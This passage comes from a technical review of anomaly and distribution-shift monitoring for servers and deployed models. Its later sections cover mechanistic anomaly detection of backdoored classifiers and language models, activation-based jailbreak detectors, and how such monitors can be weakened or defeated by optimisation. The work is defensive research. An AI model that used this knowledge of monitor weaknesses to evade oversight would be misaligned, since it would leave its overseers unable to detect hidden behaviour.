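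1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous readings counted as detected | 30 | 2,853 |
| False alarms | 270 | 270 |
| Precision | 10% | 91% |
| Detection rate | 1% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

Random guessing scores better when anomalies last longer. It is fairer to count each anomaly once, however long it lasts. The random detector would then have nine or ten detections and 270 false alarms, a precision of about 3%. Including a random detector in the comparison would also have revealed this problem.

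Newer benchmarks fix some of these faults. Wu and Keogh released an archive in which each series has exactly one anomaly, so a detector only has to locate it. This avoids crowded anomalies, but the archive cannot be used to measure how often a detector raises false alarms. TSB-AD, a later benchmark, compares detectors by the type of anomaly, such as single points or longer sequences, and by the number of metrics in each series.

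### Benchmarks for particular uses

Röchner and colleagues want to extend this kind of separation to the whole field. They propose grouping applications into scenarios by the properties that matter to a detector, such as the type of data, the base rate, the availability of labels and whether the detector must work live. Researchers would compare detectors only within a scenario. Financial fraud and network intrusion, for instance, could belong together if their data and other requirements match. In both, people hide their activity and each investigation is expensive, so precision should have priority.

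ADBench offers some support for the idea. No detector that works without labels was statistically the best across all 57 data sets. On artificial anomalies of particular types, though, one method was clearly best for observations that are unusual only compared with their nearest neighbours, and another for observations far from everything else.

To keep researchers from choosing whichever scenario makes their own method look good, Röchner and colleagues propose that the application should determine the measure of success and that each scenario should cover a minimum number of applications. The proposal seems sensible, but it depends on many researchers agreeing on the categories and collecting suitable data. Even then, an operator would need to test a detector locally, because the results on logs differ so much between systems that look alike.

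### Adding known faults

Local records rarely come with labels, but an operator can create labelled ones by causing faults on purpose. *ClusterLog* (2023) describes a test that used a program called PFault to simulate faults in Lustre, a file system that spreads data over many machines. The researchers treated the logs from before each fault as normal, and experts labelled the later ones by hand to make sure each anomaly was related to the fault. The manual step matters because a system keeps writing ordinary log lines after something breaks.

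An operator who deliberately adds a fault knows when it started, and so can measure the detection delay. The operator can also vary the fault's size to find the smallest one that triggers the detector, as Lakhina and colleagues did with artificial surges in network traffic. To test intrusion detection, a red team can simulate attacks, as one did at Los Alamos.

Added faults make the base rate in the test much too high, so the operator should not calculate precision directly from the results. It is better to measure the detection rate on the added faults and the false alarm rate on ordinary records, then combine them with a realistic base rate using Axelsson's formula. A test with few faults also gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If a detector finds all 20 faults in a test, and the faults are independent, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, at the 95% confidence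 level.

These tests only cover faults that somebody thought to add, and most people think of sudden ones. At least one fault should develop slowly, such as a metric that rises by a few per cent each week for three months, to test whether the detector raises an alarm before its baseline adapts.

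## Monitoring the inputs and outputs of a deployed model

When a hospital replaces a scanner, a model that reads the scans may start receiving images unlike those in its training data. The server's metrics will probably stay normal, so the hospital has to monitor the images or the model's diagnoses to notice the change.

The steps are the same as for a server, and the baseline is the model's inputs and outputs from a period when it worked well. The operator must also decide whether to look for single strange inputs or for a distribution shift, in which the whole stream differs from the training data. If somebody uploads a holiday photograph to a model that reads scans, a person should look at that case. If every scan is slightly darker than before, no single scan looks strange, but the model may need retraining.

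A covariate shift, which changes a model's inputs but not the relation between inputs and correct answers, can be harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If the hospital starts to treat more young adults, the shift is harmless because the training data included many of them and their risk is easy to predict. If the new patients are much older than those in the training data, the model's errors will probably increase.

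In a third case, a new microbe makes children much sicker than before. The patients' records look the same, but the correct answers have changed, which is a concept shift. A monitor that checks only inputs and outputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the same inputs still produce the same outputs. To detect one, the hospital needs labels, meaning records of which patients developed sepsis.

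### Judging one input at a time

A generative model can score a single input by estimating its probability density, or how densely the training data cluster around it. An input with a low density counts as an anomaly. This works for a count of failed logins, but it can fail badly for images. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to their own training images.

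This is partly because the probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), each drawn independently from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest where every number is 0, which we can treat as a plain grey image. But the squares of the numbers in an ordinary image add up to about 3,072, give or take 80, because the region where all the numbers are close to 0 has hardly any volume. The grey image has a density about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of an ordinary one, so an alarm for low density would never flag it, even though the model would practically never generate it.

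*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews other explanations. Several groups of researchers think the density depends mostly on low-level features, which are similar across data sets, and little on the content of the picture. The paper's remedy uses a reversible model to convert each image into noise. A statistical test then checks whether the resulting numbers look like independent draws from a bell curve, as they should for a familiar image. The grey image would fail because all its numbers are 0.

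Such tests avoid one error, but they still lack a model of the unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use a simple example to show why this matters. Familiar readings follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the correct density of the familiar readings flags very low readings as well as very high ones, and its ROC area is about 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the centre far below 0 flags only high readings, and its ROC area is about 0.92. The wrong model scores higher because the unfamiliar readings happen to be high, which nobody could have learned from the familiar ones. Helman and Liepins made the same point about intruders, whose behaviour an operator cannot learn from normal use.

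### The wrong question

Out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs from a different distribution than the training data, more often relies on a classifier that the operator already has. The simplest method flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low. Li and colleagues argue that this probability reflects how sure the classifier is about which known class fits best, whereas the operator wants to know whether any of them fits. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may assign an aeroplane to one of the two classes with high probability, so the method misses it. The method may also wrongly flag a photograph of a cat beside a dog, because the classifier may give neither class a high probability. Li and colleagues make a similar case against detectors that use activations.

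Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that let through 95% of familiar images. On average, detectors that used the classifiers' outputs also let through more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. A language model trained on pairs of sentences did worse, accepting more than 92% of the examples from each of two other data sets. But one of those sets has the same task as the training data, so the model may have answered many of its examples correctly, and those would not have needed an alarm.

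Adding a class for "anything else" can help a classifier detect unfamiliar inputs, but it can miss those that resemble a known class. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Another method is to train the classifier to be uncertain about a large collection of unusual images. This improved detection on most tests with new classes, but it reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which most operators would want the model to handle.

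*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) replies that faulty tests explain part of the detectors' poor performance. One benchmark had included one of the classifier's own training classes among the "unfamiliar" images, and correcting this raised a detector's ROC area from 0.326, which is worse than guessing, to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as complementary to Li's argument, and the finding does not explain poor results on benchmarks without such errors. Li and colleagues seem right that no classifier can recognise everything it has never seen. Detecting one foreseeable kind of foreign input, such as photographs sent to a model that reads scans, is a much more modest aim and can work well.

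Weak evidence about single inputs can add up to strong evidence about a stream. Li and colleagues found a ROC area of only about 0.6 when they compared unfamiliar images with familiar ones that showed several objects. If the scores are normally distributed, the two averages differ by 0.36 standard deviations. That difference is nearly useless for judging one image, but the average score of 100 unfamiliar images would be 3.6 standard errors from the baseline. If only a tenth of the new images were unfamiliar, the same evidence would require about 10,000 images.

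### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test compares a batch of recent data with a batch from the baseline. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

Z = max |F₁(z) − F₂(z)|

where F₁(z) and F₂(z) are the shares of each batch at or below the value z. Suppose a classifier gives its top class a probability of at least 90% on 80% of the baseline images, but on only 65% of the recent ones. The gap there is 15 percentage points. With 100 images in each batch, a gap of 19 points or more arises by chance in about 5% of tests, so 15 points is weak evidence. With 1,000 images in each, chance produces a gap of more than 6 points equally rarely, and the shift is clear.

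*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of applying such tests to images. It simulated many shifts in two standard collections of small images by adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one class. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected at the 5% significance level.

| What the test compares | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
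| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The classifier's probabilities for all classes | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The classifier's chosen class only | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Success of a second classifier at telling old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The class probabilities, which the model computes anyway, did best. One reason may be that they require fewer tests. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, Rabanser and colleagues divided 5% by the number of tests. To raise an alarm, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.005 with ten class probabilities, but below 0.000016 with 3,072 pixel values.

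The tests also detected shifts that required no action. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has separate training and test sets that researchers usually treat as random samples of the same data. The test found a difference between them, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this did not harm the classifier's performance. In another collection, the baseline images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other, which did not harm performance either.

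To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling a few of the new images that the second classifier most confidently recognises as new, and checking the model's answers against those labels. This required labelling 0.1% to 1% of the images. But the most unusual images may be harder for the model than the rest, so the check can overstate the harm.

An operator who monitors a live model with a daily test at the 5% level will get a false alarm every 20 days on average. A stricter level makes false alarms rarer but doesn't eliminate them, and CUSUM has the same drawback.

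### Betting against the baseline

A conformal test martingale limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. Unlike CUSUM, it does not need a model of the data before and after the change, which *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) gives as a reason to prefer it.

The monitor first gives each observation an anomaly score, such as the size of the model's error or the input's distance from the nearest training example. It then turns the newest score into a p-value by ranking it among all n scores so far, including itself:

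p = (number of higher scores + u × number of equal scores) / n

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Suppose the new score is the 100th, three earlier scores are higher than it, none are equal to it, and u is 0.5. The new score counts as equal to itself, so p is (3 + 0.5)/100, or 0.035.

The method assumes only that normal data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the observations is equally probable. The newest score is then equally likely to have any rank, and the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores.

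The monitor now bets against this even spread. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by f(p) after each observation. The bet is fair if f averages 1 over all p-values between 0 and 1. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012) describes a family of fair bets, εp^(ε−1), in which ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the bet is

f(p) = 0.5/√p

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 0.5/0.1, or 5. A p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply the capital by 5 × 5 × 5, or 125. If the monitor raises an alarm at 100, these three p-values are enough to trigger it from the starting capital.

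The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality:

P(the capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

To see why, imagine many monitors watching normal data, each of which stops betting when its capital reaches 100. Every bet is fair, so their average capital is still 1 after any number of observations. If a share q of them has reached 100, those monitors contribute at least 100q to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. So 100q is at most 1, and q is at most 1%. Ville's inequality covers all of a monitor's readings together, whereas Chebyshev's, which follows from much the same argument, covers one reading at a time.

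A single strange input rarely sets off the alarm, because it would need a p-value of 0.000025 or less to multiply the capital by 100. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) treats a sustained run of small p-values as the sign of a shift. The bet 0.5/√p misses shifts that make the model's inputs unusually ordinary, because the p-values then cluster near 1 and the capital shrinks. Other monitors therefore split the capital between a bet on small p-values and a bet on large ones.

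*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) tests such a monitor on models that were trained to predict the quality ratings of white wines and then given red wines. With the alarm threshold at 100, the median delay ranged from 55 to 720 wines, depending on the model and on whether the score used the direction of each error or only its size. Using the direction was always faster. A score that did not use the ratings, only each wine's distance from the nearest training wine, raised the alarm after 29 wines. This score detects covariate shift well, but it would have raised the same alarm if the model had predicted the red wines' ratings perfectly.

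### When the change comes late

On normal data, three-quarters of the p-values exceed 0.25 and reduce the capital. The average across monitors stays at 1 because a few reach very high capital by chance, but in a typical monitor the capital falls by about 18% with each observation. After 100 normal observations the capital is around four billionths, and raising it to 100 would take 15 p-values of 0.01. After 4,000 normal observations, it would take about 480.

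Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the detection delay of a standard conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the time before the change. To fix this, they divide the starting capital among separate bets, one for each possible starting time, and leave each share untouched until its bet begins. The shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still holds, and the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In one simulation with a very late change, this method made detection about 350 times faster.

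Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) also restart the bets in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*. They give the bet that starts at observation s a share of roughly 0.69/(s ln² s), which is about 2.5 millionths for a change after 4,000 observations. With the bet 0.5/√p, that share would grow to 100 after 11 p-values of 0.01, instead of 480.

A late change is also harder to detect when the monitor adds new data to the ranking. After enough red wines have arrived, another red wine no longer has an unusual rank, and in some of Vovk's tests the capital stopped growing for this reason. An attacker who trains a detector to accept abnormal behaviour exploits the same weakness. The monitor can instead compare every new score with a fixed reference set, but then the p-values are no longer independent. With 99 reference scores, a new score can fall in any of 100 gaps, counting the two ends. The first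 new score has a 1% chance of falling in the top gap. If it does, that gap is probably wide, so the second score has a higher chance of falling there too, 2 in 101 or about 2%.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) solves this by betting against these exact probabilities, which depend on the earlier ranks. Liu and colleagues deduct a fee from each bet to cover the error in the reference set. At 95% confidence, the fee is 0.136 per unit bet with 100 reference scores and 0.043 with 1,000. A shift is detectable only if it moves the average p-value away from 0.5 by more than the fee, so small shifts go undetected when the reference set is small. If the alarm threshold allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, the overall limit on false alarms is just under 10%, because the reference set may also be unrepresentative.

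Liu and colleagues tested their monitor on the uncertainty of an image classifier. After 8,000 clean photographs, they switched to photographs heavily corrupted by, for example, noise or blur. With 1,000 reference photographs, the median detection delay was 51 photographs, compared with 245 for an earlier monitor with a fixed reference set. The new monitor detected 82% of the shifts within 100 photographs, while the earlier one detected none that quickly.

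These guarantees are easy to lose in practice. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies a conformal martingale with a frozen reference set to classifiers that screen for unsafe content. The paper states that it does not prove the condition that Ville's inequality requires, and it checks the false alarm rate only by experiment, over limited periods. Daily cycles violate exchangeability too, so a chatbot that office workers use by day and students use at night needs separate baselines, just as a server does.

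### Tracking harm when labels are scarce

WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, is designed to ignore covariate shifts that the model can handle. A first martingale monitors only the inputs. When it detects a shift, WATCH trains a small classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and uses it to reweight the reference data. Suppose young adults made up 20% of the reference patients but make up 40% of the new ones. Each young adult in the reference set then gets a weight of 2, and everyone else a weight of 0.75. A second martingale ranks the model's errors against the reweighted set and raises an alarm only if they are still unusual. If it raises an alarm when the first martingale has detected no shift, the likely cause is a concept shift.

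In a test with brightened photographs, the standard martingale raised an alarm when the brightening was slight and affected fewer than half of the images. WATCH raised no alarm until the brightening was severe and affected 70% of the images. On medical-spending data, WATCH also raised no alarm during a shift that did not make the model's predictions less reliable.

The alternative is to track the error rate directly. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas in which the operator decides how far a model's error rate may rise above its original level. The monitor computes a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment and raises an alarm when the bound exceeds the highest rate allowed. This measures what the operator cares about, but it can be slow. Suppose the original error rate was 8%, the highest rate allowed is 10%, and the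 rate jumps to 20% after 10,000 requests. The average since deployment takes another 2,000 requests to reach 10%, even without any allowance for chance.

Prinster and colleagues compared the two methods after concept shifts. Both allowed at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The models predicted a range for each value, and the second method tracked how often the true value fell outside that range.

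| Data | Average delay, WATCH | Average delay, tracking the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 observations | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

A standard conformal martingale was as fast as WATCH here, so the advantage of the weights is that they avoid unnecessary alarms. The comparison also set the tolerated increase in errors to zero. An operator who can accept slightly more errors might prefer the slower method, because a martingale can raise an alarm about a change too small to matter. After publication, the team corrected the theory behind WATCH by adding a missing assumption to one theorem. They found the gap with the help of an AI model, Claude Opus 5. The correction does not affect the experiments.

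Both approaches need the correct answer for every observation. If a hospital learns only after three months whether a diagnosis was right, the alarm also comes three months later. One solution, called prediction-powered inference, is to label a small random sample and estimate the rest. Suppose a second model estimates that 12% of all recent diagnoses are wrong. On 200 diagnoses that doctors have checked, it estimated 11%, but the true figure was 15%. Adding the difference of 4 percentage points gives a corrected overall estimate of 16%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develops such a monitor.

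If labels never arrive, the operator can rely only on the second model. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) lists a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues that takes this approach. But the second model also learned from old data, so a concept shift can make both models wrong at once. Even a few dozen labels a month would be a useful check.

### Language models behind an interface

Many companies use a language model that runs on a provider's computers, and their programs send it requests through an interface called an API. Providers often offer a fixed version of a model, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that they may still change the software or hardware that runs it, or the model itself, for instance to block a new way around its safeguards. A change in the answers to live requests could therefore come from the provider or from the users. A company can separate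 the two by sending the same prompts at regular intervals, because then only the provider's side can have changed.

The most sensitive measurements use log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that these can reveal a single step of additional training. Log probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method has to average out the noise. A bigger limitation is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them on request.

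*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only the text of a model's answers. B3IT looks for prompts at which the two most likely tokens are almost tied. At these prompts, a small change in the model is easier to detect when the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, is low. Suppose the model's internal scores for two tokens are equal, so each appears half the time, and an update raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises to 51%. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99%. Ten requests would then usually all return the same token, which would happen only once in 512 tries if the two were still tied. In the paper's tests, B3IT performed about as well as methods that read log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

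A user may also suspect that a provider has substituted a cheaper model from the start, which would leave no trusted baseline for comparison. If the genuine model can be downloaded, the user can run it to generate one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, rank the provider's answers against answers from such a local copy. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread, as with conformal p-values. The test uses ordinary-looking requests so that a dishonest provider cannot easily recognise it and switch to the genuine model.

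None of these methods measures harm. A detector that responds to one step of training will also respond to a harmless change of hardware. After an alarm, the operator should run a set of tasks with known answers and compare the results with earlier ones.

### A new baseline after each update

Any score that uses the model's outputs depends on the model as well as the inputs. Suppose a new version of a classifier is, on average, half a standard deviation more confident on the same images. A new score then exceeds a randomly chosen old one 64% of the time instead of 50%. A conformal martingale with 1,000 reference scores would detect this as a shift, although the inputs have not changed. The update could also hide a real shift, because the increase in confidence may cancel the drop the shift causes.

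The operator can prepare the new baseline before the release by running the new version on a stored, representative set of inputs. This avoids the weeks of waiting that a server's baseline requires after an update. The inputs should be recent but come from a period that someone has checked. The operator also has to measure the new version's error rate, since the old rate is no longer the right measure of how many errors are normal. A score that uses only the inputs can stay the same at first, though people may start to ask different questions once they notice that the model has improved.

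Each new baseline also resets the martingale's capital to 1, which adds another chance of a false alarm. With an alarm threshold of 100 and a new baseline every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be almost 12%. Raising the threshold to 1,200 would keep it below 1%.

Some models update continuously while in use, so there is no clear moment to set a new baseline. *The Premise Is the Problem* warns that this adaptation can make successive scores more dependent on one another, which breaks the exchangeability that the monitor relies on. An operator could score the inputs with a frozen copy of the model to keep the baseline for detecting input shifts valid, but would still need to check the live model's answers separately against labels.

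## Monitoring the internal activity of a neural network

Mechanistic anomaly detection examines the computation inside a neural network and aims to flag outputs produced for unusual reasons, even if they look normal. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph "aeroplane" because it shows wings and sky, or because an attacker planted a backdoor during training, a hidden rule that a small checkerboard in the picture means "aeroplane". If somebody adds the checkerboard to a photograph of a real aeroplane, the label is correct whichever reason produced it, so a monitor that checks only outputs cannot detect the difference.

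### Unusual reasons and unusual inputs

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). His example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. It usually predicts that a diamond will stay visible because the diamond will stay in the vault. But if a thief is about to replace the diamond with a perfect-looking fake, an accurate model will predict the same pictures. The owner wants to tell these two cases apart even though the predictions are identical.

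Christiano writes f(x) for some property of the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts a visible diamond. On a trusted data set, where nobody tampered with anything, f(x) varies around its mean E[f] for normal reasons. For a new input x*, he asks how much of the deviation

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from those same reasons. Whatever they leave unexplained is the anomaly.

Out-of-distribution detection, by contrast, tests only whether x* is an unusual input. It can flag a purple aeroplane even if the classifier still recognises it by its wings. A familiar photograph with a small checkerboard added may go undetected because it is almost ordinary, even though the classifier processes it in an unusual way.

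Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a "reason" or "mechanism" in a neural network. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Erik Jenner and colleagues, 2024) describes finding one as arguably the biggest part of the problem. ARC has been looking for a mathematical definition. Most experiments instead rely on the simpler assumption that a network working in an unusual way will have unusual activations.

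### A baseline for activations

Monitoring activations works much like monitoring the metrics of a group of servers. The operator runs the model on trusted inputs, records the activations at one or more layers (the successive stages of the computation) and fits a baseline to them, often just a mean and a covariance matrix. The anomaly score of a new input is the multivariate distance between its activations and the mean.

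The main difficulty is the number of activations. Each layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, produces 4,096 numbers per token. A full covariance matrix for one layer covers about 8.4 million pairs of these numbers and requires more than 4,096 trusted examples.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a detector that can be fitted to 200 examples because it ignores most of the correlations. The detector measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next at the last token of the prompt. For each layer, it standardises the 4,096 changes separately and combines them into one distance. It then applies the multivariate distance to the 32 layer distances, which have only 496 pairwise correlations. The threshold is the score that 10% of the trusted examples exceed.

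Min and colleagues tested the detector on four language models with planted backdoors. On two of the models, it missed fewer than 1% of the attacks on average. It also caught 92% to 100% of one common type of jailbreak, a prompt that uses role-play to get a model to break its safety rules. But it flagged 12% to 16% of harmless prompts instead of the intended 10%. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about one flagged prompt in 150 would be an attack. Min and colleagues propose giving a safe standard reply to every flagged prompt, so about one harmless prompt in seven would get that reply instead of a normal answer.

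### Alice and Bob

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, compared many such detectors on models with a known quirk. They fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice but to follow a faulty rule, which was sometimes right, when it mentioned Bob. One set of questions asked whether Alice or Bob thinks that a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The detectors were trained only on Alice's questions and had to flag Bob's.

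In an earlier version of the test, a detector could succeed just by detecting the name. The team therefore replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each. The trusted data used four of the Alice-type names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test data used twelve other names of each type and the hardest quarter of the questions. In the population task, the trusted questions were about large cities and the test questions were about small ones. A good detector had to flag only the switch to Bob's rule, not these harmless changes.

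The table gives the average area under the ROC curve for detectors that judged one case at a time.

| What the detector used | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, multivariate distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations, compared with their nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Estimated effects on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Estimated effects on a probe | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | not tested | 0.74 |
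| A classifier trained on common misconceptions | 0.64 | not tested |
| Change in the answer after rephrasing | 0.51 | not tested |

The "estimated effects" are the mechanistic features. The team estimated how much replacing one component's output with its average would change the model's preference for "yes" over "no". In a variant, the team estimated the effect on a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any input. The detector counted the active features that had never been active on trusted data.

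The mechanistic features took more work but did not consistently help, as EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported for Mistral. In the full version of that update, EleutherAI got its best average for single cases, 0.87, from plain activations and the multivariate distance. The one striking exception was a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the nearest-neighbour comparison scored 0.51 with activations and 0.96 with estimated effects. However, combining the two kinds of features did not raise the average.

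The method of scoring activations made little difference, far less than the task or the model. The multivariate distance and the nearest-neighbour comparison tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.97.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
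| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

No detector worked on every task with both models. The "best" columns overstate likely performance, because an operator without labels would not know which detector to choose. The science questions were accidentally flawed, because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Every test case therefore looked different from the trusted data, no matter who the question mentioned.

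Llama had not properly learned Bob's behaviour on three tasks (hemispheres, sentence pairs and science), so there was little to detect. But the detectors also did badly on populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned the behaviour.

More encouragingly, the detectors did about as well on Mistral when Bob's rule gave the correct answer (0.84 for the nearest-neighbour comparison of activations) as when it gave a wrong one (0.81). So they could sometimes flag a normal-looking output with an unusual cause, which is the aim. But they may have been responding to the model recognising a Bob-type name rather than to the faulty rule.

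### A small shift among thousands of numbers

EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* found a measure that predicted where detection would work:

S = (distance between the Alice and Bob averages)² / total variance of the activations

Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's activations were less separated than Mistral's.

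A simplified example suggests why the change comes in that range. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent activations, each with a variance of 1. If S is 0.01, the squared distance between the averages is about 41, so Bob's cases are on average 6.4 standard deviations from Alice's along the line that joins the averages. A detector that used only this direction would make almost no mistakes. But the squared multivariate distance adds up the squared deviations in all 4,096 directions. It averages 4,096 for Alice's cases, with a standard deviation of about 91, and 4,137 for Bob's. This difference is less than half a standard deviation, so the ROC area is only 0.62. If S is 0.1, Bob's average is about 410 higher than Alice's, and the area exceeds 0.99.

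EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging. Llama was less quirky than Mistral but still clearly quirky, so a model could apparently develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods would miss. The group then gave the work a lower priority.

A detector might do better if it first removed most of the harmless variation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to do this. The operator trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary text that contains no triggers, so the reference model learns the suspect model's ordinary computation but not its hidden behaviour. The anomaly score is the difference between the two models' activations, which should be close to zero for ordinary prompts.

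### Scoring a whole batch

A detector that examines many test cases at once can look for the direction in which the anomalies differ from normal cases. On Mistral, EleutherAI used this method to raise its best average area under the ROC curve from 0.87 to 0.94. On the sentiment task, the batch method reached 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best single-case detector. The gain on Llama was smaller, from 0.76 to 0.79 on average.

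The method first rescales the activations so that trusted data would have a variance of 1 in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test cases vary most. If a share π of the cases comes from Bob, and these are δ standard deviations from Alice's along some direction, the variance in that direction is

1 + π(1 − π)δ²

In the example with S at 0.01, δ² is 41. If half the cases are Bob's, the variance along Bob's direction is about 11. In a batch of 1,000 cases with 4,096 activations each, chance alone produces a direction with a variance of about 9, so Bob's direction should stand out. The detector can give it more weight when scoring each case. If only 5% of the cases are Bob's, the variance is about 3, which is too small to distinguish from chance variation.

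This method also shows which cases are responsible, unlike an average over a stream of scores. It depends on the anomalies having something in common. EleutherAI notes that Bob has a single faulty strategy, so his cases probably share one unusual mode of operation. If every anomaly were of a different kind, a larger batch would help much less. The results come too late to block the first harmful output, so the method suits a review of stored requests better than live protection.

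### How far trusted examples account for an output

Another general weakness of activation detectors is that a model optimised against them can defeat them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) introduces an activation-free method that measures how far a set of trusted examples can account for the model's output on a new input.

The method makes many small random changes to the network's parameters and records the loss on each input after every change. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the changed network gives to its original answer. If the network labels two photographs by recognising wings, a change that damages this ability will raise the loss on both, but may not affect the loss on a photograph that the network labels because of a checkerboard.

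The following losses are invented.

| Change | Trusted aeroplane | New aeroplane | Image with checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The losses for the new aeroplane image have a correlation of 0.96 with those for the trusted one, while the losses for the image with the checkerboard have a correlation of 0. In its simplest form, the method averages these correlations over all the trusted examples and raises an alarm when the average is low. For image classifiers, it can instead average within each class and use the highest average, because a normal image of an aeroplane only has to resemble other images of aeroplanes.

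Keenan and colleagues also argue that backdoors should behave differently because a successful one has to depend on parameter changes that hardly affect the model's ordinary answers. A backdoor that spoiled those answers would be easy to notice. They checked this on a tiny network with about 12,500 parameters, where 208 directions of parameter change accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity on ordinary images, compared with 1,605 on images with the trigger.

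The main test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. It covered 25 combinations of attack and data set in which the attacker had altered 5% of the training images. The measure was the defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (1 + fall in attack success − fall in accuracy) / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, while one that cuts the attack's success rate from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy by three percentage points scores 0.935.

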